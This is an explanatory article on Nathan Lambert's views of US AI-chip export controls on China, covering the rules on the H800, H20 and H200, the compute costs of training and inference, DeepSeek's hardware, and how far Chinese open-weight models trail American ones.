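# Nathan Lambert on chip export controls and the US–China AI race

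## Nathan Lambert and the US chip controls on China

Nathan Lambert is an American AI researcher who builds language models, publishes how he built them, and writes Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. Since early 2025 he has also commented regularly on how far the United States can hold back Chinese AI by restricting the chips that Chinese companies buy. It restricts them through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The US has applied these controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has rewritten them repeatedly. Lambert expects them to limit how widely China can use AI more than its ability to train strong models. He also wants the United States to respond to China's openly released models with better ones of its own.

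Lambert arrived at Berkeley in 2017 to study microelectromechanical systems. He decided to work on AI but, as he recounts in his Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2*, could not persuade the well-known AI professors there to supervise him. He still moved into reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and finished his doctorate in 2022. That May he joined Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly released models. When ChatGPT made one branch of reinforcement learning famous, he wrote a viral blog post explaining it, and Hugging Face had him build a team. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, where he led work on post-training, the stages that follow a model's first large training run. His Tülu 3 project of autumn 2024 aimed to post-train the base version of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had. He then worked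 on Ai2's Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models, which he concedes were far from the frontier in performance.

Lambert has left Ai2, though many profiles still place him there. Play Podcasts dates the audio version of his farewell post to 2 June 2026, and he names no new employer in it. The conference organiser AI Engineer's *Nathan Lambert* page describes him as the founder of Interconnects, his newsletter, and of the ATOM Project, his campaign for more US investment in open models. He was still producing the newsletter's podcast on 2 December 2026, according to radio.dk's *Interconnects* listing. PulseAugur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission*, an automated summary of one of his mid-2026 posts, lists advising agreements with Mercor and Arcee AI. Arcee builds open models, so Lambert has some stake in the policy he argues for. He told Grace Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects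 on China’s AI Labs*, that he supports open models because they guard against a concentration of power in a few companies.

Lambert's first-hand knowledge is of AI models, and his best-known discussion of the controls was with a chip specialist, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI hardware. The podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed them together for about five hours in February 2025 because the Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled American ones. The conversation, their only known joint work, is published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*.

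### Training, inference and open weights

Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Each prediction error leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, then tune it towards answers that people prefer. They may then train it on mathematics or programming problems, using software to check the results and reward success.

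DeepSeek's models show how much the second phase matters. As Lambert explained to Fridman, the company pre-trained one base model and then post-trained it in two different ways. One produced DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model released in December 2024. The other produced DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Chips have to generate the tokens in those steps as well as in the answer itself, so a reasoning model needs more computation per answer.

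Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, or weights. Lambert described the weights as very big matrices of numbers, which a person can run on a computer with no internet connection. Used this way, the model sends nothing back to DeepSeek, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends every question to the company's servers. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, which is the standard Ai2 sets itself. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers and uses a permissive licence but does not release its data or training code, so outsiders can use its models far more easily than they can rebuild them.

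### The three chip properties that matter

Developers train and run most large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia makes most of them. The US rules have been based on three properties of these chips, each of which matters for a different part of training or running a model.

The first is raw speed, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would then need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, working at 40% of its peak speed, would take roughly 500 years to complete them.

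Labs therefore split the job across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results over links called the interconnect. If those links are slow, expensive processors sit idle waiting for one another.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, matters most in inference. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it does little arithmetic on each weight. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H20, which Nvidia made for China, could reach 57. When a chip serves many users together, it uses each read of the weights for all of them, and FLOPs begin to matter again.

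The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the server versions of four chips. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without "sparsity", a technique that doubles the headline speed on Nvidia's spec sheets. The last column is total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

| Chip | Speed (trillion FLOPs per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP |
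|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | about 15,800 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | about 15,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | about 2,370 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | about 15,800 |

Patel told Fridman that the H20 had about a third of the H100's FLOPs, but on these figures it has 15%. That makes it a much weaker training chip than he suggested, though it does have more memory bandwidth than the H100.

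### From the H800 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, and officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse by default. The bureau gave mainly military reasons, including nuclear weapons design and autonomous systems, but also cited surveillance and human rights. It restricted chip-making equipment in the same rule because China could otherwise have used American tools to make the chips itself.

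The 2022 control applied only to chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the interconnect figure excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, so memory bandwidth did not count toward it.

Nvidia could comply by selling chips that failed either test, and it chose to fail the interconnect test. The H800 is an H100 with its interconnect bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing performance unchanged. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes how Nvidia designed its China chips around this one parameter. US officials came to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", which fits the H800's figures in the table.

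In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect test, as described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of interconnect speed. The H800's TPP is more than three times that, so its legal sale to China ended.

The revision also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. According to CSET, officials worried about Chinese firms buying weaker chips in larger numbers, but could not lower the TPP limit without also restricting gaming cards and obsolete hardware. Density separates modern chips from old ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a full licence if its density reached 5.92. Exporters of chips just below that level only had to notify the government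 and wait for an answer. This requirement began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

The H20 falls just under these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, and its performance density is about 2.9 on a chip of roughly 814 square millimetres. To meet the limits, Nvidia cut most of the chip's computing performance. It kept the full interconnect and used faster memory than the H100's. The rules had stopped limiting interconnect speed by then and had never covered memory.

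Chinese companies showed little interest in the H20 at first. By early 2025 they were ordering more of the chips for use with DeepSeek's models, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The earlier thresholds had not covered memory bandwidth. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge. AMD's comparable MI308 fell under the same restriction.

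The H20 ban lasted three months. By July the Trump administration had assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Brooke Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that the controls would only encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. Fortune (2025) repeated that complaint in August.

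### The H200 and the position in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would open chip exports to China further, to include the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's FLOPs and more memory bandwidth than any other chip in the table. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, moved licence applications for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits.

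The conditions were heavy. A chipmaker could ship to China at most half as much of a product as it had shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that American buyers would face no delay, an independent American laboratory had to test samples from the shipments, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The US government also took 25% of the sales, collected as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

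Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the controls, told a House committee on 14 July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Limited deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Luke James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was by then rationing imports through its own case-by-case licences. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

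On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive after Huang stepped down the week before, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. That counts against at least the simple form of Huang's case for selling, since allowing sales did not keep Chinese customers on American hardware. His defenders can reply that the US allowed sales too late, after three years of controls had given Beijing good reason to want its own supply. Nvidia had US approval for the sales when it stopped, as the headline of a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), shows.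 Nvidia's decision does not bind AMD, whose MI325X the January rule names as another chip that qualifies for review.

The government had meanwhile turned to chips that never enter China. Since 2023 Chinese companies had needed a licence to buy controlled chips for their subsidiaries abroad, but they could still rent access to chips owned by others. CSET pointed out this gap when the 2023 rule appeared. Katie McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the government had moved to close it three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that the rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.

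The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's terms, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million across linked sites, equal to about 760 H100s, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, except those to qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

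The bank Jefferies forecast that the change could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reported, though Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up for the lost revenue.

As of early December 2026, a US company may still apply to sell H200-class chips to China, officials refuse applications for stronger chips by default, and large-scale rental abroad needs a licence. Some of this may change, since the November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February, to obtain a licence.

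## Why Lambert expects chip controls to limit the use of AI more than its training

Lambert gave his view of the controls on the Lex Fridman Podcast in February 2025. Fridman had just summarised *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. The essay defended the controls as a way to stop China building extremely powerful AI. Lambert called this "very abstract". He saw few plausible futures in which China cannot train AI models, but he thought the controls could cap the number of chips it has for running them.

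Lambert's main evidence was DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported training on about 2,000 H800s. He took this as a sign that a focused team can reach the frontier with a number of GPUs that is not very hard to get. Serving a product as popular as ChatGPT might take 100,000 GPUs. A country that can get thousands of chips but not hundreds of thousands can therefore train a good model but not offer it to everyone who wants it. Lambert considered limiting use a much easier goal for the controls than one that depends on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

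Both numbers are rough. The 2,000 GPUs cover only the final pre-training run, and Lambert said labs usually use two to four times that run's compute on experiments. A lab doing all of this work in the same period would need up to 10,000 GPUs, still a tenth of the serving figure. The 100,000 was an illustration rather than a count of anyone's chips. Patel gave the real example of Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s and disclosed buying more than 400,000 GPUs. But he said most of the others were used to recommend Instagram videos, so the ratio is weak evidence of what chatbots need.

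The difference in scale also matters for smuggling. Amodei argues that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He values 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at about $1 billion. At that price, 2,000 chips would cost $40 million and 100,000 would cost $2 billion. Smugglers could therefore plausibly supply a training run, and perhaps one large service, but not a whole country's AI industry.

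### Reasoning models and the cost of an answer

Lambert thought reasoning models strengthened his argument because they use more compute for each answer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, along with a breakthrough result on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Lambert estimated that o3 cost $5 to $20 a puzzle, whereas Patel estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT question cost cents. OpenAI was also losing money on its $200-a-month subscription, and Lambert took this as a sign that subscribers were using a lot of GPU time. He doubted that a Chinese company could offer such a service under even moderately strong controls.

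He also pointed out that o3 was very good at programming. A lab with enough chips to run such a model widely could use it to speed up its own experiments, in which case a limit on use would also slow research.

Long answers are expensive partly because they fill up a chip's memory. Before choosing each new token, a model works out how relevant every earlier token is. Each token has three sets of numbers, called the query, key and value. The model compares the new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then uses the results to decide how much weight to give each earlier value. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the answer grows, so the software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache (KV cache), instead of recalculating them.

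For a given model, the cache grows in proportion to the text's length, as Venkat Somala explains in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Lambert told Fridman that memory use rises with the square of the length, but only the computation grows that way, because each new token must be compared with every earlier one. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

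The cache needs this much memory for each token:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for the model storing both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes up about 0.33 megabytes.

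Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and runs a copy of this model on each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if the weights take up 70, as in the earlier example, 10 are left for caches. When its memory is full, the chip can produce about 40 tokens a second for each user. The table does not account for the length of the questions or the memory that other software needs.

| | 500-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
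|---|---|---|
| Cache per answer | 0.16 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Answers in progress on each GPU | 60 | 3 |
| Time per answer | 12.5 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Answers completed per second by 1,000 GPUs | 4,800 | 12 |

The same chips complete only 1/400 as many long answers as short ones, because each long answer takes 20 times as long and only a twentieth as many fit in memory at once. Patel priced an H100 at roughly $2 an hour, regardless of how many people use it. At that rate, a short answer costs about a hundredth of a cent and a long one costs nearly 5 cents.

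The example is close to the worst case because the weights leave so little memory free. With more spare memory, a chip can handle so many short answers at once that arithmetic becomes the limit, which makes the fall smaller. Better software also helps. DeepSeek's version of attention, the mechanism that compares tokens, shrinks the cache by more than 90%, according to Somala. But the fall cannot be much less than 20-fold, because the chips still have to generate 20 times as many tokens.

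### Why the H20 was a gap in the rules

The H20's low FLOPs kept it within the US rules, which did not cover memory until April 2025. It has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so in the example above it could work on seven 10,000-token answers at once instead of three. With 500-token answers, its low FLOPs would hold it back. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an H20 working at 40% of its peak speed would produce less than a fifth of the H100's output.

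The example again exaggerates the H20's advantage on long answers, because a single H100 has so little memory to spare. Somala puts the H20's peak output at 20% above the H100's when few users share the chip. Even so, the H20, which the US allowed Nvidia to sell to China, was better for some reasoning work than the banned H100.

The H20 also sold in large numbers. Patel told Fridman that Nvidia had shipped a million of them to China in 2024. Together they could do as much arithmetic as about 150,000 H100s, but had the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million. Patel expected a ban because Nvidia had just cancelled its H20 production orders for 2025. Yet by spring ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million, worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It urged the government to block the shipments and add a limit on memory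 bandwidth to the rules. Officials restricted the H20 shortly afterwards.

The IFP also questioned the distinction between training and inference. Labs now use inference chips during training to generate synthetic data and the trial answers scored in reinforcement learning. A shortage of these chips would therefore limit a lab's ability to train models as well as serve them.

### Running models on weaker chips

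Somala also gives reasons to doubt Lambert's conclusion. A GPU typically uses only about 10% of its arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic between chip generations, so Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. Inference also runs well on small, scattered clusters. China has many of these because dozens of companies bought GPUs in 2023 for models they later abandoned. A country short of the best chips may therefore find it easier to run models than to train them.

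Somala goes further and argues that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would let China run twice as much inference as the United States on one-fifteenth of the hardware. This is much less convincing. He relies on a claim that DeepSeek-R1 costs about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, but that figure matches the gap between the two companies' list prices, so it includes OpenAI's profit margin. American labs can also copy the methods DeepSeek publishes.

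Lambert's reporting from China in 2026 partly supports Somala. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that every lab was short of Nvidia chips for training and would buy more if it could. For inference, researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips and other alternatives. They thus described a shortage in training, where Lambert had expected the controls to matter less.

But he thought China had too few chips for inference. He told Shao in May 2026 that Huawei's chips worked for running models but that Huawei did not make enough for so many buyers. Chinese labs could train a giant model, he said, but could then barely serve it because they lacked Nvidia's newest server racks. Some labs saw little point in releasing models that size. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, had reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware. *Assessing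 Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a study by the think tank IAPS, concluded that the roughly 890,000 H200s allowed under the January 2026 rule would let Chinese labs deploy AI on a scale they could not then manage.

Lambert later linked training and use more closely than he had in 2025. Labs design models that they can afford to serve, and the income from serving them pays for the next training run. He told Shao that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had enough usage to fund another tenfold increase in training compute. If he is right, controls that limit use will eventually hold back Chinese training too by reducing labs' revenue, though more slowly than a direct shortage of training chips would.

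### Amodei's case for controls

Amodei wants the controls to limit training directly. He argues that cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on building smarter models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such systems, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not, the US and its allies would lead at least for a time, and they might keep the lead because AI systems can help build better ones.

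Lambert did not see DeepSeek's success as evidence against the controls, because they were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He also wanted the US to ban the H20.

Amodei and Lambert disagree mainly about how many chips a frontier model will need. If a few thousand are enough, the controls will not stop Chinese labs from training one. If a model needs a million, the controls could prevent both its training and its mass use. Lambert was describing the models of early 2025, while Amodei was predicting those of the next two years. Amodei's forecast also depends on very powerful AI arriving soon. When Fridman pressed him for a date, Lambert added a few years to the AI executives' predictions and got 2030 or a little later. He said he took Amodei seriously but that company leaders "have different incentives".

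Amodei also writes that the aim is to prevent military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and daily life. But if the controls work as Lambert describes, Chinese hospitals, companies and ordinary users will have less AI to use. A government short of chips can still put its armed forces first, so civilians may well bear most of the shortage.

### Why the timing matters

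Huang objects that the controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage Chinese chipmaking. His objection is stronger the longer AI takes to bring large changes. Patel told Fridman that if AI brings no great change within five or ten years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". But he expected large changes sooner and thought that limiting China's compute was the only way for the US to gain a sizeable advantage, since China has at least as much talent and can build power plants and data centres faster.

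Lambert said this assumes that China, which is spending heavily on chip production, could, given enough time, learn to make advanced chips, produce more of them than the rest of the world and sell them everywhere, perhaps with subsidies. Meanwhile, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, would have sold fewer chips. Those lost sales matter because each generation of chip factory costs more than the last, and Lambert noted that only a manufacturer with enormous demand can pay for the next one. Patel put the cost of a leading-edge plant at $30 billion to $40 billion or more.

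So far the lost sales have not had that effect. Huang complained in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). But buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. The IFP had pointed out that spring that every chip made for China used factory capacity that could have supplied someone else. By 2026 Nvidia was earning up to $120 billion a year in profit, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Losing China would hurt Nvidia far more if demand for AI chips fell, and in that case Patel thinks the controls were a mistake.

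China's progress in chips gives the argument more support. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap in computing speed between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, though it did not expect China to take the lead soon. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production sped up as US controls tightened. It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. According to Patel, China had started to prioritize semiconductors in the late 2010s, and the US had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced chips before it imposed the wider controls of 2022.

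Selling chips again would not necessarily remove China's reason to make its own. Lambert said in 2025 that the US had shown Chinese leaders that it intended to control the technology, and that this would be hard to undo: "The card has been played." ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a later review of the Chinese debate over the H200, supports his view. It found that authoritative commentators warned against renewed dependence on American chips, citing Washington's reversals over the H20.

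Patel also warned that the less access China has to advanced chips, the less it has to lose by attacking or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them. This danger exists whether or not AI advances quickly.

### Lambert's position on chip sales

Amodei, Somala and the IFP all called for a ban on the H20. A search of Lambert's interviews and posts found no clear statement for or against selling the H20 or the H200, though he publishes so much that the search may have missed one. In his comments, he describes the controls' likely effects without recommending a policy.

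Lambert can be noncommittal even about the effects of export controls. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he mentions an analysis showing that companies run Chinese models on fewer GPUs per copy, which makes the models slower and leads to errors. He adds that "you could argue" this is due to export controls "or not".

In May 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that, as an American, he wanted US labs to lead in every part of AI, but he did not say whether the controls were a good way to achieve this. He told Shao that Anthropic pushed "very aggressive China narratives". When she asked about Huang's argument that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers would keep them from moving to Huawei, Lambert said he thought they would buy both companies' chips because they needed every chip they could get. He said that whether Huang turned out to be right would depend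 on how many chips Huawei could make.

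## Whether the controls have slowed DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published on Interconnects shortly after V3's release, Lambert argued that the training cost DeepSeek reported for the model, about $5.5 million, covered only a small part of what the company had spent. The reported figure had suggested that a Chinese lab could reach the frontier on a budget too small for export controls to block.

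### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion. The total was 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Patel gave for an H100, pre-training cost $5.3 million. Later training stages added a small amount.

Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3 model, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Most of the difference comes from the design of the models. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which divides most of its 671 billion parameters into groups and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's model, also a nearly 12-fold difference. DeepSeek therefore performed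 roughly as many operations per hour on an H800 as Meta did on an H100.

Matching Meta was an achievement, because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data between the chips that hold its groups of parameters, and the H800's interconnect runs at less than half the H100's speed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software to make up for the slower links. They also did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and can nearly double a chip's speed. Lambert quotes SemiAnalysis's view that the H800's interconnect is still fast enough for most of the usual ways of dividing up a training job, so the handicap was smaller than it looks.

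Lambert allows for experiments using two to four times the compute of the final run, which would add $11 million to $21 million at the same price. Labs test ideas in many small runs so that they seldom waste a large one. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to choose the method for Tülu 3. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the published cost excluded this research, and Lambert acknowledged this in a later edit.

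His higher figure, nearer $500 million, covers a year of running the whole company, including chips, electricity and staff. The estimate is loose, and he admitted that he knew little about business costs in China. But the scale is plausible, since $500 million would rent about 28,500 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. This figure is also more relevant for judging the controls, because a lab with only enough chips for the final training run could not have worked out how to build V3.

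### DeepSeek's chips

Lambert cited outside estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. He attributed the higher figure to Patel. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave a larger estimate of 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, which includes the H800 and H20, plus 10,000 A100s. The H20 figure in the table is the 50,000 minus the H100s and H800s.

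| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until the October 2022 rule |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until the October 2023 revision |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not without a licence since October 2022 |
| H20 | about 30,000 | Until April 2025, and again from that summer |

The total overstates DeepSeek's training capacity. The H20s are so slow at arithmetic that the 50,000 newer chips have only about as much computing power as 24,500 H100s. DeepSeek also shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it and uses AI for trading. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that running them costs $944 million. Over four years that would be about $640 million a year, close to Lambert's estimate, although he relied partly on Patel's chip count.

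High-Flyer bought the A100s in 2021, before any controls, and the H800 was legal for the first year of the controls. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 entirely on legally acquired chips. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a large gap, but weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed, which did not take away chips that Chinese companies already had. But if the estimate of 10,000 H100s is right, DeepSeek must have obtained them through smugglers, resellers or data centres abroad.

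### Lambert's visit to Chinese labs

When Lambert visited China in spring 2026, the stricter rules had been in force for more than two years. In 36 hours in Beijing, his group visited Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, which makes the GLM models), Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University. He also visited Alibaba and the Ling team at Ant Group. DeepSeek was the only lab the group wanted to visit but could not.

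Lambert's clearest evidence that the Nvidia shortage slows labs down came from a lab that told him how long its pre-training run had taken. He told Shao that the length shocked him. He took it as a sign that the lab's largest cluster was small, since more chips would have finished the run sooner. A long run is also risky, because if it fails, the lab has lost months of time on its most valuable equipment. He said most American companies now try to keep pre-training runs to a few months at most.

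Lambert also learned that labs with many users run their models on Huawei chips. Some labs with few users said they had been told to buy the chips and had done so, but left them unused. He did not believe that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Huawei hardware, and said that only tiny models had been trained on it. He expected ByteDance and Alibaba to keep up longer than the start-ups because they had long used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access now restricts such use.

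In his Interconnects account of the trip, Lambert calls the Chinese labs perfect "fast-followers". Reproducing what another company has already done depends more on careful work on data, model design and training code than on original ideas. He thought Chinese researchers were more willing to do this work and less inclined to fight for their own ideas. Many of the main contributors are students. Interconnected (2026), a blog by someone else on the trip, also describes interns who stay for a year or two with full access to a lab's data and compute. Lambert wondered whether Chinese models would always resemble the American ones of three to nine months earlier.

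The labs had good reason to manage what Lambert saw. He told Shao that they wanted to impress Western audiences and chose their visitors accordingly. He also said that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in on the meetings. Some researchers had their managers in the room. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs Lambert had named commented under his article that rivalry between the labs was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Lambert had also attributed researchers' reluctance to discuss social questions to humility, but he withdrew that passage and attributed the reluctance to their upbringing and education instead.

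These problems weaken his account of the culture more than his account of the chips. A lab that wants to impress foreigners gains little by admitting that its training runs take too long or that it leaves Huawei's chips idle. It might exaggerate its need for Nvidia's chips to encourage the US to sell them, but that motive less easily explains the admission about long training runs.

### How far behind Chinese models are

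If the shortage were holding Chinese labs back more each year, their models should be falling further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using Artificial Analysis's index of test scores. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November.

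By 3 December the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. Release-day figures therefore show the gap at its smallest. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, using its own index. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put Chinese models four to six months behind.

The gap is wider on some other tests. Barry puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, which analysed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Labs' ability to practise for public tests may partly explain the difference. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a lab can build training tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. Kimi K3 scored higher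 than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work at SemiAnalysis.

They also measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. For reasoning models, this took 8.5 months, counted from OpenAI's o1. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months counted from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or six counted from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each generation, but that trend rests on only three generations, and the American labs kept improving while the others caught up.

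Lambert told Shao in May that he expected the gap to grow, because the largest American labs earn enough to pay for much bigger training runs. It has not grown so far by Raschka's measure. Lambert also proposed testing whether an open model would work at all for him in something like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by the end of 2026. By August, Cloutier and colleagues judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks as Anthropic's models, so Chinese labs seem to have largely passed this test. Lambert's forecast of a growing gap may still come true, since it depends on investors becoming less willing to fund labs that earn little. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

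All of these measures leave out unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic may have finished training its Mythos model about 114 days before it released Fable. If the American model that Kimi K3 matched had been finished that long before its release, the true gap would be nearly seven months instead of three, minus any similar delay at Moonshot. The measures also leave out ByteDance, which Lambert calls China's only frontier lab with closed models.

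### Keeping up with less compute

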